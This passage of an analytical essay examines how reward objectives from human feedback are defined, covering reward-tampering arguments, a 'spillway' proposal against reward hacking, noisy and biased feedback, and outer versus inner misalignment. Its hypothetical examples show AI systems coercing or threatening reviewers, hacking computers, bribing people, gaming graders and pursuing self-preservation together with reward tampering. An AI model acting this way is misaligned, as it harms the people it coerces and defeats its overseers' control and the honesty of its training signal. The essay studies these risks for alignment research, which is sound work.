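4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little according to both.
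5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough options for action can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first and third assumptions mean that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously, and the second and fourth mean that it finds it worthwhile to test them. It could hold a card with "1" printed on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. If it receives a reward of 1, reward does not track the box. No such test can count against the other hypothesis, because whatever the agent receives is by definition the signal. The fifth and sixth assumptions are that a way of controlling the signal permanently probably exists, and that people who try to take the card away will probably lose. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling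 its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

For the system that writes pull requests, the two hypotheses are that rewards track useful code and that rewards track clicks. The feedback record fits both, so neither an ideal learner nor a researcher trying to determine the training objective could choose between them from the record alone. The test with the card does not settle what the objective was either, because it shows how the apparatus behaves, and the designers may have intended the box all along.

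### Disputes about the assumptions

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope object that a system trained with rewards isn't necessarily trying to get them. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may be about something other than reward, such as winning at chess or fixing bugs. Pope agreed that an AI would probably want to control the button that issues its rewards, but thought it would want this in order to stop anyone from changing its values.

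Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that observes information about its goal. In many common training methods, the training algorithm receives the reward but the network never gets it as an input. Such a network can still learn that it is in training and guess what earns reward, but applying the argument to it requires the further claim that it would adopt reward as its goal.

Cohen answered that some tasks require a system to pursue reward deliberately. Suppose it has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must treat the early rewards as evidence of what counts as success, find out what produces them and then produce more. He argued that once the system had learned this strategy, it would at least consider using it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. The example is a good argument that a very general learner must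 be able to investigate its rewards, but it is less convincing about what the learner would do with that ability in a job where it already has a settled idea of success.

People are a difficult case for both sides. In *Reward Function Design*, the researcher Steven Byrnes points out that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted. On his account, the brain's reward function would favour taking the drug, but people judge plans by a learned estimate of value, and that estimate is unfavourable. Some people even take medication that blocks a drug's effects, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Cohen thought human restraint was poor evidence about agents that get all their goals from reward, because people also have innate drives. But Byrnes's explanation would apply to any agent that judges plans by a learned estimate of value before receiving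 the rewards.

Cohen also accepted that some assumptions fail for some systems. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably be strongly biased towards the view that rewards come from winning, because a theory about the computer that runs the game would be far more complicated. He expected agents that do useful work in the wider world to need a model of that world anyway, so the theory about the signal would add little complexity. Experiments are also less attractive to an agent that cares only about the near future, since each one takes up a larger share of the time it cares about, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot use them.

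Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid reward tampering, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, and give their main concerns about each. Their argument is therefore strongest for a capable agent that plans far ahead and keeps learning from the rewards it sees while it acts. The argument gives less reason to expect tampering from a system whose rewards stopped before deployment.

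### Where tampering belongs

Researchers who agree about what tampering is still classify it differently. Everitt and colleagues place their whole paper under outer alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term. Everitt and colleagues study what an agent would have reason to do if it optimised the rewards it received. On the physical reading, such an agent is still pursuing its training objective, so when it tampers, the fault must lie in the objective or in how the designers implemented it.

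*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces tampering in connection with goal misgeneralisation, which is an inner alignment problem. Its executive summary notes that misgeneralisation can occur even when the goals are perfectly specified, then describes tampering as a particularly concerning possibility. It soon cites the 2022 argument to support the claim that self-preservation together with tampering, if feasible, is the best strategy for maximising reward.

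These statements are compatible only if "goal" and "reward" refer to different things. A system that tampers has generalised badly if judged by the goal its designers had in mind, but very well if judged by the reward the apparatus emits. Cohen co-wrote both papers, so the difference in emphasis need not reflect a disagreement about how such a system would behave.

Byrnes counts tampering to get reward as specification gaming, which he treats as nearly a synonym for outer misalignment. His example is an AI that has human feedback in its reward function and kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback. This is nearly the same as Shah's farm example, and Byrnes blames a learning process that fits the system's motivations too closely to the reward function, including its errors. But he also mentions a plan to edit the reward function when he explains inner misalignment.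 In that case, the system acts on its learned estimate of value, and if the estimate is wrong, a correction after the plan has succeeded comes too late.

A system can therefore rewrite its reward function for opposite reasons. One system does it to get more reward, and another does it to protect its existing goals from further training, much as a person takes medication to stay off a drug. On Byrnes's account, the first has learned its reward function too well and the second has learned something else. Someone who saw only the altered code could not tell which had happened.

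In two footnotes to *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo treats tampering as a separate category. He notes that a policy can get high reward by tampering even when the untampered reward function would have rated its behaviour very low. If designers run a reward function on hardware that is very easy to hack, and the agent learns the goal of hacking it, neither "outer" nor "inner" misalignment seems to him quite the right description.

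A separate category for tampering avoids a forced choice between "outer" and "inner", but Ngo gives it a small role. He does not expect tampering to be a major reason that policies learn bad goals, because it is a complex strategy that an agent would be likely to carry out only if it already had bad goals. Experiments can test this prediction. He makes an exception for agents that learn to manipulate their human supervisors during training episodes. He writes that this could count as tampering, but that it is so similar to other misbehaviour that "outer" and "inner" will do for most purposes. The extra category is therefore least useful when the feedback comes from people, because manipulating them can be both an ordinary way to earn approval and an attack on the process that gives it.

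### Wanting the reward or wanting to deserve it

The two readings also describe different goals that a system could acquire. It might want its work to meet the standard, or it might want the reward to arrive. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a 2026 proposal by Anders and Alex from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers deliberately encourage something like the first goal. Anders and Alex are concerned that flawed training will sometimes reward a model for cheating and may teach it dangerous motives as a result. They suggest giving the model a relatively harmless motive that explains the cheating, a desire to score well on the current task. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

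They define the score as an explicit or implicit function of the model's output, set by the developer, not a number stored somewhere. Their analogy is a student who wants good grades. If the teacher records too low a grade by mistake, this student still takes pride in work that has everything the teacher was looking for. A student who cared instead about the entry in the register would be upset and might be tempted to change it.

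The definition gives developers a way to remove the incentive to cheat in deployment. During training, the scoring function is whatever computes the reward. In deployment, the developer sets it to return the maximum for any output and tells the model so. A model that believes this has nothing to gain by cheating, just as an agent with maximal reward in every state has no reason to tamper. If the model cared about a stored number instead, telling it about the change would not be enough, because someone would also have to control the database.

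Wanting a high score is still different from wanting to be useful. In one of their examples, a model cannot write a script that passes all its tests, but can get the maximum score with a command that makes the program exit early. During training, it would use the command. In deployment, where the maximum is already guaranteed, it would try to fix the script and admit failure if it could not. The score is closer to the modest idealised reading than to what the user wants, because it is a fixed function of the output and keeps any errors the developer built into it. Such a model would gain nothing from a farm of captive reviewers, unless the developer had defined the score as whatever the reviewers click.

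Anders and Alex present the proposal as tentative, and were still running experiments when they published it. They warn that the desire for a high score could displace better motives during training. They also warn that the proposal would not help with cheating that has become a reflex, because a reflex does not depend on wanting anything. A model might also associate its skills with seeking a score, and stop trying hard once a developer has promised it the maximum score.

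## When random feedback still defines an objective

The idealised and physical readings both score a policy by an average, so neither needs reviewers to be consistent. We can write the score so that it shows where chance comes in:

J(π) = E[ F(s, a, ω) ]

Here s is a situation that arises under the policy π, a is the action π takes in it, ω is everything that varies in the evaluators, such as who is on duty and how tired they are, and F is the resulting feedback. Averaging F over s, a and ω gives one number, J(π), for each policy, so J is an ordinary function even though F is random. This requires that the average exist and that the definition specify everything the probabilities of s, a and ω depend on. The expected return in CoinRun is also an average, taken over random levels, and is generally accepted as well defined.

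### Why training needs only samples

Nobody has to calculate J in order to improve it. Suppose a system chooses between patches, and its parameters θ determine the probability π(a) of submitting patch a. If r(a) is the average reward for that patch, then:

J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a)

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇π(a) r(a) = E[ F × ∇log π(a) ]

The symbol ∇ means the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. The last step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to turn the sum into an average over the actions the system takes. Training can then estimate this average by letting the system act, recording the reward, and making the action more likely in proportion to the reward. A single verdict can replace r(a) because it equals r(a) on average. This estimator is called REINFORCE, and many current training methods are based on it.

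If reviewers merge 95 percent of useful patches and 10 percent of useless ones, a system that submits useful patches with probability q has a score of 0.10 + 0.85q. Some updates will lower q because a reviewer happened to refuse good work, but the average update raises it.

The same method works when actions have consequences over many steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's probabilities of moving from one state to the next drop out of the calculation because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. The algorithm can therefore learn from samples without a model of the environment. It works without any information about why a reviewer clicked Merge, which is convenient for developers but also means that it cannot be used to determine which reading of the objective is right.

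### Noise that ignores the act

Suppose that a faulty button reverses each verdict with probability ρ, whatever the patch. A patch that reviewers approve with probability p now gets a reward if they approve and the button works, or if they refuse and the button fails:

p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

With ρ = 0.2, useful patches earn a reward 77 percent of the time instead of 95, and useless ones 26 percent instead of 10. The rates are closer together but in the same order, and this holds for any ρ below one half. At exactly one half, every patch earns a reward 50 percent of the time, and above it the order reverses.

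This kind of noise mainly slows learning. At ρ = 0.45, the gap between useful and useless patches shrinks from 0.85 to 0.085, and estimating that gap to the same relative precision takes about 360 times as many verdicts.

Real evaluators may wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject, or the reverse. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the rate of wrong acceptances ρ₀ and the rate of wrong rejections ρ₁. If R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the average observed reward is:

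(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R* + ρ₀

The order stays the same as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. Someone who knows both rates can undo the distortion by subtracting ρ₀ from each observed reward and dividing by (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). The result is correct on average, but it varies widely when the divisor is small.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. In the model, the outcome of training depends on the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. This difference equals 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the checker's two error rates. If it is positive, training drives out incorrect answers, and the noise changes how fast accuracy rises but not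 where it ends up. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, training drives out correct answers. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code with artificial noise in the rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of the difference, as predicted. Even without noise, training in the mathematical model cannot strengthen a correct answer that the system never produces.

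The rule about ρ has an exception when the policy influences how many verdicts it gets. Even noise that does not depend on the act can then change the ranking of policies. This matters for the previous section's version of the physical reading, which adds up rewards over every occasion on which someone could merge. When ρ = 0, ten useful patches earn 9.5 rewards on average and 50 useless ones earn 5. When ρ = 0.2, the ten earn 7.7 and the 50 earn 13, because every extra submission is another chance of an accidental reward. The ranking is safe only if the score is an average per verdict, or if every policy gets the same number of verdicts.

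### Errors that depend on the act

Now suppose the button works, but reviewers trust patches that come with a confident note saying that all tests pass. They merge 97 percent of useless patches that carry such a note. A system that submits only these patches scores 0.97, while one that submits useful code scores 0.95. Collecting a million more verdicts wouldn't change this. J has a definite value for every policy here, but the policy it ranks first produces useless patches.

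The formula for the gradient shows why these errors do more harm than random flips. Let b(s, a) be the average feedback for an act minus the feedback it deserves. The average update is then:

E[ R* × ∇log π(a) ] + E[ b(s, a) × ∇log π(a) ]

The left-hand term is the update that correct feedback would give. If b is the same for every act, the right-hand term is zero, because the probabilities of all acts add up to 1, so the policy cannot make them all more likely at once. If b is larger for some acts than for others, the right-hand term pushes the policy towards the acts that evaluators overrate. Cai and colleagues accept that their correction does not fully remove this bias when error rates depend on the answer's content. They cite evidence that such errors are common in AI graders, some of which accepted 35 to 66.8 percent of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step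 by step.

Mistakes in an answer key also produce errors that depend on the act, even if the mistakes were made at random. Training uses the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, so averaging can't remove the error. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this situation in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They took a set of mathematics problems whose keys were supposed to be wrong, removed the roughly 16 percent whose keys were right, and trained a language model on the rest. It scored between 8 and 10 percent lower on standard tests than the same model trained on correct keys, although its average reward in training was 149 percent higher.

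Zhu and Kang's explanation is that the model could easily reproduce the wrong answers because it had produced them itself before training. The model did very well on an objective that was well defined but wrong. They also argue that studies of random flips are a poor guide to practice, because most automatic checkers are deterministic and make the same mistake every time. They dispute earlier reports that models learn nearly as well from random rewards.

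Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Training on the originals instead of the corrected versions lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent across five models.

The two papers disagree about how much a statistical correction can help. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections still worked in tests where the noise violated the corrections' assumptions, but Zhu and Kang found that one of these corrections did little better than plain GRPO on wrong keys. The results may differ because the papers used different kinds of errors. Mistakes that resemble what the model would say anyway are closely related to its choices, which makes the right-hand term large. No overall error rate describes such mistakes well.

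### Evaluators who disagree

Averaging treats disagreement between evaluators much like noise, but the result depends on what the evaluators are asked. Suppose that 60 percent of reviewers value patch A at 1 and patch B at 0.9, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If reviewers give scores, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.94, so B wins. If they only say which patch they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the time. The same opinions would therefore favor B if the developer trains on scores and A if the developer trains on comparisons.

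Reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses comparisons. Developers usually fit a reward model to them, which is a network that predicts human preferences and supplies the rewards in training. The standard method assumes that people are noisily rational, so it infers the difference in value between two patches from how often people choose one over the other.

To match a 60 percent preference, the method must place A about 0.41 above B. It cannot represent that the minority cares much more about the difference than the majority does.

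Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this method learns when choices depend on information missing from the reward model's inputs. This "hidden context" includes the evaluator's identity, mood and instructions. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the method ranks alternatives by their Borda count, a rule also used in some elections, which here is each alternative's average probability of beating the others.

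One consequence is that the ranking of A and B can depend on a third patch. Suppose that everyone values patch C at 0.5:

| Patch | Average score | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.94 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 0.50 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores A above B when the comparisons don't include C. Adding C reverses that order, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody likes C best. The objective therefore depends on which alternatives the developers chose to show people.

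Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which alternative has the higher average value. In a different group, 60 percent might value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40 percent value A at 0.9 and B at 1. A again wins 60 percent of comparisons, but now it also has the higher average, 0.96 against 0.40. No method that uses only the comparisons could distinguish this group from the original one.

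The learned ranking matches the ranking of the averages if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every alternative, independently. Ordinary carelessness may meet this condition, but a lasting difference of interests does not, as a hypothetical example in the paper shows. A chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the few who need it would gain far more from reading about it than the others would lose.

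Average scores are not always the better objective. They give more weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. Under either objective, J is well defined once the developers have settled who the evaluators are, what question they answer and which alternatives they see. It would be a mistake to treat a reward model trained on comparisons as a measure of what people value on average.

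Hidden context also affects real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons came from people asked to choose the more helpful answer and half from people asked to choose the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52.4 percent of the prompts, and the model trained on the harmlessness data for 3.7 percent. The model trained on both preferred it for 25.1 percent, a compromise that neither group of evaluators had been asked for.

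### Feedback that changes with the policy

So far the reviewers have stayed the same whatever the system did. But people who work with a system for months may come to trust it, grow careless or learn to like its style. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this problem for systems that make predictions. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and define its performative risk as its average loss on that distribution:

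PR(θ) = E[ loss of model θ on data from D(θ) ]

This is a well-defined function of θ, but "the best model" could now mean two things. A performative optimum has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of all models on the data it produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. In an illustrative version, the chance of heads is 0.70 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. An initial forecast of 0.70 makes heads come up 74 percent of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.74, which raises the frequency to 74.8 percent, and further retraining settles at the stable point of 0.75, where forecast and frequency agree. Average squared error is lowest at a forecast of about 0.83. Heads then comes up only about 77 percent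 of the time, so the forecast is exaggerated, but it makes the coin more predictable and lowers the error from 0.1875 at the stable point to about 0.1833.

Sometimes there is no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, although a forecast of one half has the lowest performative risk. An objective can therefore be well defined even if training never converges.

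Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges, and that stable and optimal models lie close together, if the loss has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Without such conditions, stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there can be several stable points. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to policies that change their own rewards and environment, and prove that repeated retraining on a modified objective reaches a stable policy under certain assumptions.

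For human feedback, the physical reading corresponds to the optimum, because it scores a policy by the rewards people would give after the policy has affected them. Whether training moves a system towards that optimum depends on which effects the algorithm takes into account. Suppose an episode (one complete run, after which the situation resets) is a week in which the system submits ten patches to the same reviewer. If the system threatens the reviewer on Monday, the reviewer merges more patches from Tuesday to Friday. The return for the week includes those merges, so the policy gradient makes threats more likely. The algorithm needs no model of how threats work, because the sampled rewards already include their effect.

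If each patch is instead its own episode, Monday's update uses only Monday's verdict, even though the reviewer is still frightened on Tuesday. Tuesday's update rewards whatever the system submits that day and gives Monday's threat no credit for it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the usual derivation assumes only the policy depends on the parameters and treats everything else as constant, so it leaves out any influence on later training data.

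In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a learner picks up on such influence. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point off the next round's. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so cooperation was a sign that it had found the hidden incentive.

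REINFORCE on its own almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, many learners cooperated, although the rewards were exactly the same. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without any such selection. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so high rewards tend to follow its cooperation, and Q-learning can treat that correlation as an effect of cooperating.

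Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles changed what its users liked. Population-based training raised its accuracy faster, but also changed the users' interests faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender. These small artificial environments show that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in language model training. But developers who train several models and keep the one with the highest rewards are also selecting for influence on reviewers, even if no single update does.

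On the physical reading, a policy's score may include everything the reviewers would do after months of pressure. But an algorithm that treats each patch as an episode improves only the reward from the reviewers as they are today. So anyone who defines the training objective as what the process is "really" optimising has to include the learning algorithm and the episode length in the definition, as well as the reviewers.

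J(π), as defined so far, also has no single value if reviewers' memories change their feedback. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) instead studies rewards that depend on the previous state of the environment as well as on the current policy. Reviewers whom an earlier version of the system has deceived may refuse patches that they would once have merged, so the same policy gets one score before the deception and another after it. J is a function again only if its definition includes a starting point, and estimating it from the one history that actually happens is harder. davidad mentions a related difficulty with methods that learn from one very long run. These methods rely on averages over time matching averages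 over everything that could have happened, and he thinks the two don't match in the real world.

### Coerced reviews in numbers

The two readings can disagree even without these complications. Suppose reviewers are stable, share the same standards and make independent errors. Under no pressure, they merge useful patches with probability 0.95 and useless ones with probability 0.10. Under coercion, they merge everything.

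| What the system does | Physical score per review | Idealised score per review |
|---|---|---|
| Submits useful patches to free reviewers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Submits useless patches to free reviewers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Submits useless patches to coerced reviewers | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both columns are well-defined averages, but the policies rank differently in each. On the physical reading, coercion scores highest of the three, even without counting the extra reviews a farm would make possible. On the idealised reading, it scores no higher than sending the same useless patches to people who are free to refuse them.

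Suppose the feedback record contains 10,000 reviews, none of them coerced. Any such record is equally probable under both columns, and 10 million more reviews would not change that. With the faulty button, by contrast, which patches are better can gradually be learned from more data.

A coerced review would not settle which reading is correct either. Under both readings, the reviewer clicked Merge, and the dispute is over whether that click should count. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem similarly leaves a reviewer's values open even when every click is known. The developers' response to the click could settle the matter. If they delete it as a false measurement, they are treating the objective as the judgement of free reviewers, whereas if they knowingly train on it, they are accepting whatever the feedback process produces.

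### Wrong, undefined or unspecified

The first commenter on Shah's post leaned towards the physical reading and called the policy-scoring function in both of his scenarios "ill-defined". The commenter put "function" in inverted commas, apparently because the process was stochastic. But randomness does not by itself make an objective ill defined, since the expected feedback is a function of the policy whenever the average exists and the relevant probabilities are fixed. The complaint could still be right for another reason, and the commenter might have meant any of three faults.

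An objective is wrong if it gives every policy a score but ranks bad policies above good ones. The reviewers who trust confident notes define an objective with this fault, and so do the wrong answer keys. Fixing it requires changing the feedback rather than collecting more of the same.

An objective is undefined if its definition gives some policy no score, or gives policies scores that cannot be compared. With reviewers who have memories, the objective is undefined until somebody fixes a starting point. A count of merges with no end date is also undefined. A policy that earns 9 rewards a day forever and one that earns 100,000 both have an infinite total, so the count does not rank the farm above honest work. One can complete the definition by adding, for example, a time limit or a discount that gives later rewards less weight.

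An objective is unspecified outside the data if several complete definitions agree on everything in the feedback record and nobody has chosen between them. Each column in the table of coerced reviews is a complete definition, so neither is undefined, but the developers in Shah's scenarios never said which one they meant. More data from ordinary reviews cannot settle which definition applies. The developers can settle it by choosing one, or by writing down a policy for handling unusual feedback before training.

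The reply combined two of these complaints. It described the function as incorrect but adequately optimised, which means that the physical objective was wrong. It also contrasted Shah's scenarios with cases such as CoinRun, where people agree on what the reward would have been in situations that never came up. This contrast implies that the objective in Shah's scenarios was unspecified. The two complaints conflict because a function can be wrong about the farm only if it gives the farm a score, and if the objective was unspecified, nobody chose that score.

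"Undefined" fits the scenarios less well, though that depends on the standard. The scenarios fall far short of the formal world model that davidad requires, but so would almost any objective involving people, even if its evaluators never made random errors. By an ordinary standard, either reading gives a definite score once somebody describes the reviewers, conditions and period in enough detail.

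The reply concluded that both scenarios are mainly failures of Reward Specification, the task of finding a J whose best policies are desirable. There is a good case for this if the developers never chose a J, because they left the task unfinished. But leaving it unfinished doesn't show that the system was faithfully optimising a bad objective. If the developers had written down the idealised column in advance and trained on the same 10,000 reviews, they would have finished the task and ended up with the same system.

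## Classifying failures by what the objective would have rewarded

A natural way to sort failures is to ask whether the training objective approves of the bad act. If it does, the objective is at fault, and if it doesn't, the system has departed from a sound objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set this out using three objectives, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues:

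- The ideal objective, or "wishes", describes the good behaviour that the designers have in mind.
- The design objective, or "blueprint", is what the designers actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is whatever best describes what then happens.

In outer misalignment, the design objective differs from the ideal one. In inner misalignment, the revealed objective differs from the design one.

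One of their examples is an agent in a simulated world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, another bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When researchers replaced that bot with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own penalties. The design objective was a program that kept running throughout the test, so the researchers knew what it returned for the agent's behaviour.

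The revealed objective is harder to identify because it changes with the setting. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system does the corresponding task well there. In training, the agent's behaviour was consistent both with visiting the spheres in order and with following its partner, but in the test setting it was consistent only with following its partner. They also require that developers could quickly tune the system to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

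*Outer vs inner misalignment* begins with a version that does not need a revealed objective. Ngo imagines taking a policy that earns high reward in training and running it in a new environment without further training. If it behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalise. Competent but undesirable behaviour is an outer misalignment failure if the original reward function would give it high reward, and an inner one if the function would give it low reward. Competent behaviour that people want counts as aligned whatever reward it gets, since otherwise a policy could be classed as inner misaligned while doing what people want.

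### The pull-request scenarios under each reading

For the system that writes pull requests, either reading of human feedback can serve as the design objective:

| Reading of the objective | Score for the farm | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | Low | Inner | Inner |
| Physical | High | Outer | Outer |

Each row is consistent, but neither matches the majority answers in Shah's poll, which put the two scenarios in different categories. Under the physical reading, Scenario 2 is also an outer alignment failure, because Ngo's test does not depend on the system's reasons.

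The three-objective scheme can also classify a failure as both outer and inner. Suppose the system in Scenario 2 aims for power over people and makes its captives merge code only to keep them busy. On the physical reading, Ngo's test still classifies the farm as an outer failure. On the three-objective scheme, the failure is outer because the design objective differs from the designers' wishes, and also inner because the system's aim differs from the design objective.

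Shah concluded that this kind of test can leave a failure unclassified even when everyone knows exactly what happened. Anyone applying it must first choose a counterfactual by specifying the circumstances in which people "would have" given a reward.

A few months before the quiz, Shah and colleagues used a similar story as a hypothetical example of goal misgeneralisation. A company trains a system to write pull requests and gives it access to the internet. The system learns the goal of getting people to click Merge, and for a while the best way to do this is to write useful code. Later it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge everything it submits.

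That classification is easier to defend here than it would be for the farm, because the company in the story trains the system on the scores of a reward model fitted to programmers' comparisons. If the reward model takes only the code and the request as input, bribing someone does not change its score for a useless patch. The design objective is then a program again, and anyone can run it on the patches that people took bribes to merge. The failure is inner if those patches score badly, and outer if they are worthless but score well. In Shah's quiz, the reward comes directly from the merge, so there is no such program to run.

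Shah and colleagues also discuss a real case that they could not classify, involving InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that few of the questions in training were harmful. If so, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same rewards as "give an informative answer unless it does harm", and the failure would be inner. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have preferred the advice, and then the failure would not be goal misgeneralisation. One of the developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

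Noise alone does not prevent us from classifying the failure. If 60 percent of raters prefer the advice to a refusal, the feedback favours the advice on average and the failure is outer, whereas if only 40 percent do, the failure is inner. The developers could estimate the percentage by showing both answers to more raters. But the category could then change when the developers hire different raters, even if the model stays the same.

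### Objectives that only safe models can optimise

In November 2020, Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, defined outer alignment as a property of an objective, not of a failure. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if the best policy for its behavioural objective would take no action that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

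The definition refers to the best policy because a system can have a dangerous goal but be too weak for the goal to matter. One commenter imagined a robot whose goal is to beat him at chess. A weak robot just makes good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug his tea.

Hubinger reserved inner alignment for mesa-optimisers and added two broader conditions. A system has objective robustness if pursuing its behavioural objective perfectly would also be acceptable by the standard of the base objective. It has capability robustness if it continues to pursue its behavioural objective well in new situations. Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment, and adding capability robustness implies that the system does nothing bad. Outer and inner misalignment therefore do not cover every failure, since a system with good aims can still pursue them badly in new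 situations. Both conditions depend on the behavioural objective, which Hubinger defined as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot determine it.

The discussion under Hubinger's post focused on the phrase "infinite data". A reader asked which distribution the data come from, and Hubinger added a footnote saying he meant optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. Ngo replied that a model only ever encounters a finite number of data points, so it could meet this standard by memorising the answers. He assumed Hubinger meant every data point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger said he did not, because that condition was stronger than he needed and its reliance on a counterfactual made it harder to define.

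Another commenter thought this did not answer Ngo. A model that has only memorised the answers always earns a perfect score, but intuitively it is not intent aligned. If such models never count as intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

This objection succeeds if intent alignment covers inputs that the model never gets. If it doesn't, a model that has memorised all the right answers is harmless, because Hubinger's data include everything the model encounters in deployment. But whether an objective is outer aligned then depends on which inputs turn up, and developers cannot know that in advance.

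For reinforcement learning, Hubinger's footnote specified the optimal policy in the Markov decision process that the model experiences. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Ngo asked whether Hubinger meant the process in training or in deployment, and what the "actual" process could be when the world keeps changing. Hubinger answered that he meant deployment, and that a more abstract description of the state can include the changes. But he conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, in which case outer alignment starts to break down as a concept.

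A comment under *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes the same difficulty. In some new circumstances, the process that provides rewards applies so poorly that it is unclear what optimising it would mean. The commenter set this aside, but it cannot be ignored for human feedback, because the captives on the farm are exactly such a case until somebody decides whether their clicks count.

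Once the developers have chosen a reading, Hubinger's definition applies again. On the idealised reading, if reviewers judge everything the system does, no optimal model builds a farm, so this scenario doesn't count against the objective being outer aligned. On the physical reading, some optimal models build farms, so the objective is not outer aligned.

### Counting the training environment as part of the objective

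Hubinger published his definition during an argument with John Wentworth, who drew the boundary elsewhere. Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) treats the training environment as part of what the designers have to get right. When training happens before deployment, outer alignment then means that every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment.

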